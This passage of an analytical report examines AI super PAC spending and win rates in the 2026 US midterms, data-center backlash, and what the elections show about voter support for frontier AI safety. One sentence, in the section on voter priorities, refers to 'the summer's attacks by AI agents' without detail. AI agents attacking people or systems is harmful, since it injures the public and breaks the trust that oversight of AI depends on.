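White's two groups total 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from Fairshake's own count. Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still reported a win rate of 80 percent. But about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

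White concluded that AI super PACs had the same record, winning all the safe races but putting most of their money in the other races behind candidates who lost. But leaving out safe seats measures only whether spending might have changed a result. A donation to a safe incumbent can still buy goodwill with someone who will vote on AI bills for years. Neither network's win rate measures how much of this goodwill it gained, and votes on preemption in the next Congress would be better evidence.

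### What the Democratic victory owed to AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress for several reasons. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, saw the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over data centers had also helped Democrats in key races. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

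South Carolina is the strongest case that AI affected a major race. Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", and her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won a seat that Republicans normally hold safely. But she said in a statement to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, that voters also wanted lower costs, an end to the war and better health care, and the result alone cannot show how many votes each issue moved.

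AI was still a low priority for most voters before the summer's attacks by AI agents. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg reported in June, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39. It may have become more important to voters by November, though those worried about AI could have been thinking about its effects on jobs or children rather than catastrophe.

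Opposition to data centers is an even poorer measure of support for frontier safety. People may object to a data center because it could raise their electricity bills or because they do not want it nearby. A state could meet those objections by moving the building or making its owner pay for new power lines, without requiring any safety tests. Safety groups can ask the new members for stricter rules on AI companies, but they cannot claim that voters elected those members to require independent audits.

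The party totals do not measure support for frontier safety either. Public First backed Republicans as well as Democrats, so some of its candidates lost in the Democratic wave. Both networks also showed many voters advertisements that never mentioned AI. The Bores primary came closest to a public contest over a frontier safety law, but both leading candidates had supported that law.
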